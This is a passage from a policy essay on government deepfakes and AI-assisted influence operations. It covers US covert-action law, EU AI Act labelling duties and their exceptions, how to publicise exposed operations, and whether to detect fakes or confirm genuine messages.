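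Foreigners would have no representative of their own in a compulsory review. Such a review might have stopped the Pentagon's vaccine campaign, which senior American diplomats opposed, but Filipino doctors would still have depended on those diplomats to speak for them.

A committee chaired from the White House also could not restrain the White House, whose staff posted the picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong weeping. The public could not see whether the committee ever refused a proposal. Most of what outsiders know about the procedure for software flaws comes from one document published in 2017. If the government published the number of proposals and approvals each year, without details, people could at least tell whether the presumption against deepfakes had any effect.

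### What the law allows

American law forbids the government to influence its own public covertly. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* defines covert action as government activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while keeping the American role hidden. The president must make a formal finding before authorising such action. The law, as reproduced in OpenJurist's *50 USC 413b*, bans any covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". The ban is now in section 3093 of Title 50 of the US Code and binds the executive branch.

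Because the ban depends on intention, it does not clearly cover a fake made for foreigners that Americans also happen to see. It also exempts traditional military activities, and Tramazzo thinks a separate law on military cyber operations probably puts deepfakes that support a military campaign under that exemption.

The ban also does not cover anything the government posts openly. The White House aimed its altered photograph at Americans, but the ban did not apply because the White House posted it from its own account and the subject was an arrest in Minnesota, not conditions abroad.

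The European Union's AI Act regulates open posts more than secret ones. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to tell viewers that it is artificial, in a way they can notice without special tools. Companies that provide generators must build machine-readable marks into the output. Generators already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, according to *You talkin to me*, a guide by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

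Article 50 of the EU AI Act binds public authorities. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include them among the users who must disclose deepfakes. The guidelines' definition of a deepfake includes realistic depictions of people who never existed, whether or not the maker meant to deceive. The guidelines also cover organisations outside the EU that post deepfakes on the open internet.

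On this reading, the White House would now have to label a picture like the one of Levy Armstrong. Calling it a meme would not help, because the lighter rule for satire applies only to works that viewers can plainly recognise as satire. But a European regulator seems unlikely to enforce this against the American president.

The labelling rule has exceptions where governments have most reason to hide their use of AI. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses it (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). A defence ministry's contractor could therefore run AI-made personas posing as citizens without labelling them. A Verfassungsblog post, *The AI Act National Security Exception*, warns that national security is difficult to tell apart from public security, so officials may dispute where the exception ends. The police may also leave deepfakes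 unlabelled when a law authorises their use against crime.

The rules for text are looser. A published AI-written text on a matter of public interest needs a label unless a person has properly reviewed it and somebody publicly takes responsibility for it. The European Commission gives the example of an AI-written storm warning on a weather service's social media account. If an official approves the warning first, it needs no label. This gives agencies a sensible incentive to review their text, because an AI label makes people doubt true headlines as well as false ones, while a human check can catch mistakes. A police force may be able to skip both the review and the label, since an unreviewed AI-written warning about a terrorist threat needs no label if the law authorises it.

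Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* reported in September 2026 that US federal legislation on political deepfakes is "essentially nonexistent", but many states require disclosures on potentially deceptive advertisements and are less strict with obvious satire. In New York, Democrats asked election officials to investigate a Republican campaign for leaving the required label off an AI advertisement, which the candidate said was satire.

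Labels appear to reduce support for unfamiliar candidates, so campaigns have an incentive to claim the satire exemption. A state could weaken that incentive by adopting the European test, which depends on whether viewers would recognise the satire rather than whether the candidate intended it.

Labeling an advertisement as AI-generated may also not tell viewers what is misleading about it. Ken Paxton, James Talarico's Republican opponent in Texas, used an AI-generated Talarico to deliver remarks based on things Talarico had said, with some wording changed and some context missing. A notice that the voice was synthetic would not have told viewers about either change.

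These state rules cover campaign advertising, so they probably do not bind the state itself. If a governor's press office posted the same video as official information, it would not be an advertisement for a candidate. An American government that openly posts a realistic fake therefore does not have to label it under any of the rules described here, except the distant European one.

### How to publicise other sponsors' operations

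Governments and companies that uncover another actor's influence operation must decide how much to disclose. Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, wants AI companies to publish regular threat reports, as social media companies have learned to do over the past decade. AI companies see activity that platforms and governments may miss. Their reports give journalists and researchers leads, build a public record and let other companies act. After OpenAI shared what it knew about the International Burke Institute, Meta disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. It also reported that the operators had tried to place fabricated papers by invented authors on real academic sites.

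People and organizations whose names the operators used without permission benefit too. The institute listed at least three current or former Council on Foreign Relations experts who had never heard of it, and UNICEF denied being its partner.

However, ordinary news coverage of misinformation made Americans and Poles doubt true statements. Whether a public alert helps on balance depends largely on how far the fake has spread. In an invented example, 2,000 people have seen a fake and a tenth of them believe it. A national news story corrects half of the believers, or 100 people, but it reaches 500,000 people and makes 1% of them, or 5,000, reject a true message later. If 850,000 people had seen the fake, the same story would correct 42,500 believers and still make 5,000 people reject a true message. This comparison counts every belief equally, although one believer who refuses a vaccine might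 matter more than many people who doubt an ordinary headline.

This is a reason to avoid loud publicity for small operations, but not to keep them secret. Facebook privately told the Pentagon in 2020 that it had spotted the accounts, and the Filipino public did not learn of them until 2024. A company can describe a failed operation in a routine report that specialists will read, notify anyone the operators impersonated, and save press conferences for fakes that have reached a large audience.

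A company's reports cover only operators who use its services, and the company may be slower to expose its own government or a large customer than to expose Russia. Similarly, few governments will publish reports on their own operations. The public record would be more balanced if independent researchers could examine the evidence and publish cases that neither companies nor governments want to discuss.

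Anyone who publicly exposes an influence operation should also report its reach. OpenAI did this for the Burke Institute, which it placed at the low end of the third level on a six-level scale. Given only a headline such as "Russia used ChatGPT to build a fake institute", readers have to guess how many people were fooled. Views and replies from real users are more informative than the number of accounts or posts, which mainly reflects the operators' effort. Inflated figures in the press would also help operators look successful in the progress reports they write for their superiors.

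The evidence for this rule is indirect. Hoes and colleagues suspected that their reassurance failed because readers needed a number, but none of the studies described here tested whether giving a number works.

Investigators should name the sponsor when the evidence allows. If they reveal a fake without saying who made it, people may blame the kind of recording it appeared in, as the German participants did, or the sponsor they already suspect, as in Taiwan. But a wrong accusation would damage the accuser and make it easier for later culprits to deny responsibility.

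The Brookings authors suggest that journalists borrow the "confidence levels" that intelligence analysts attach to their judgements. A report could state with high confidence that the operators worked from Russia and with low confidence that a particular agency paid them. OpenAI came close to this in October, when it named Russia and noted a possible link to Politology but named no agency.

A warning should tell people how to confirm what is true. "Beware of deepfakes about the water supply" gives a resident of La Paz a reason to doubt the next real announcement. A better notice would state that the clip is forged, that the water company plans no cut, roughly how many people have seen the clip, and which page and telephone line always carry genuine notices. This resembles the prebunking that raised voters' confidence in the election count, because it explains how the institution works as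 well as which rumour is false.

Ukraine also warned the public to expect a deepfake of Zelenskyy before the fake surrender video appeared in March 2022, and his office disowned the video at once. The video was clumsy, so the case does not show that such preparation would work against a convincing one. The Brookings report points out that soldiers who have heard that orders may be fake might delay or ignore genuine ones. It recommends a separate check, such as a verification code, to show that an order is legitimate.

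### Whether to flag fakes or confirm real messages first

A government with a limited budget can pay for software and staff to flag fakes, or for systems that let people confirm its own announcements. Flagging covers more kinds of material, because it can catch forged "leaks", invented citizens and false war footage, which are not presented as official announcements. It also works on material whose makers would never sign it, and readers don't have to check anything themselves.

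The main objection is that detectors make too many mistakes among official images, where fakes are rare. Brookings researchers add that any improvement in detection can help forgers make better fakes, since they can adjust their work until it passes the new detector. Supporters of detection can reply that some operators are less careful and that cheap fakes still need catching. That is a good reason to give detectors to investigators and newsrooms, who can check a flag before acting on it, but not for a ministry to publish the flags.

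Confirmation works however convincing the fakes are, and it protects urgent, unlikely announcements, which general doubt harms most. It depends on people checking, and though few seem likely to, a few in the right positions can protect many others. A radio editor who confirms a warning before broadcasting it protects thousands of listeners, and a head teacher who checks an odd order protects a whole school. An authority could begin with such people, and give everyone else a web page and a telephone number for checking messages, including those they have seen only as screenshots.

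A more serious objection is that confirmation could favour the powerful. Witnesses and whistleblowers rarely have official signing keys, and a minister caught on a genuine recording could dismiss it because it was unsigned. Governments that adopt signatures should therefore say that a missing signature proves nothing, though the public may still distrust unsigned recordings. Signing tools for journalists and human rights groups would reduce the problem, but a frightened witness may have good reason not to leave a traceable record.

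Agencies that issue emergency warnings should put confirming that their messages are real ahead of detecting fakes, because wrongly flagging a real flood warning as fake could lead to deaths, and a digital signature cannot cause that error. The case for election offices doing the same is almost as strong. Intelligence services and fact-checkers need detection more, because they look for hidden operations, and the people running those will not volunteer proof of origin.

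Platforms could help governments disclose their own synthetic media and warn the public about other synthetic media by preserving the marks and records that files already carry. The European Commission strongly encourages this, but Article 50 does not require it of platforms that merely host users' material. In the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, most marks did not survive uploading. A duty to preserve them would cost governments little, but it would not catch careful operators, who strip the marks before posting.
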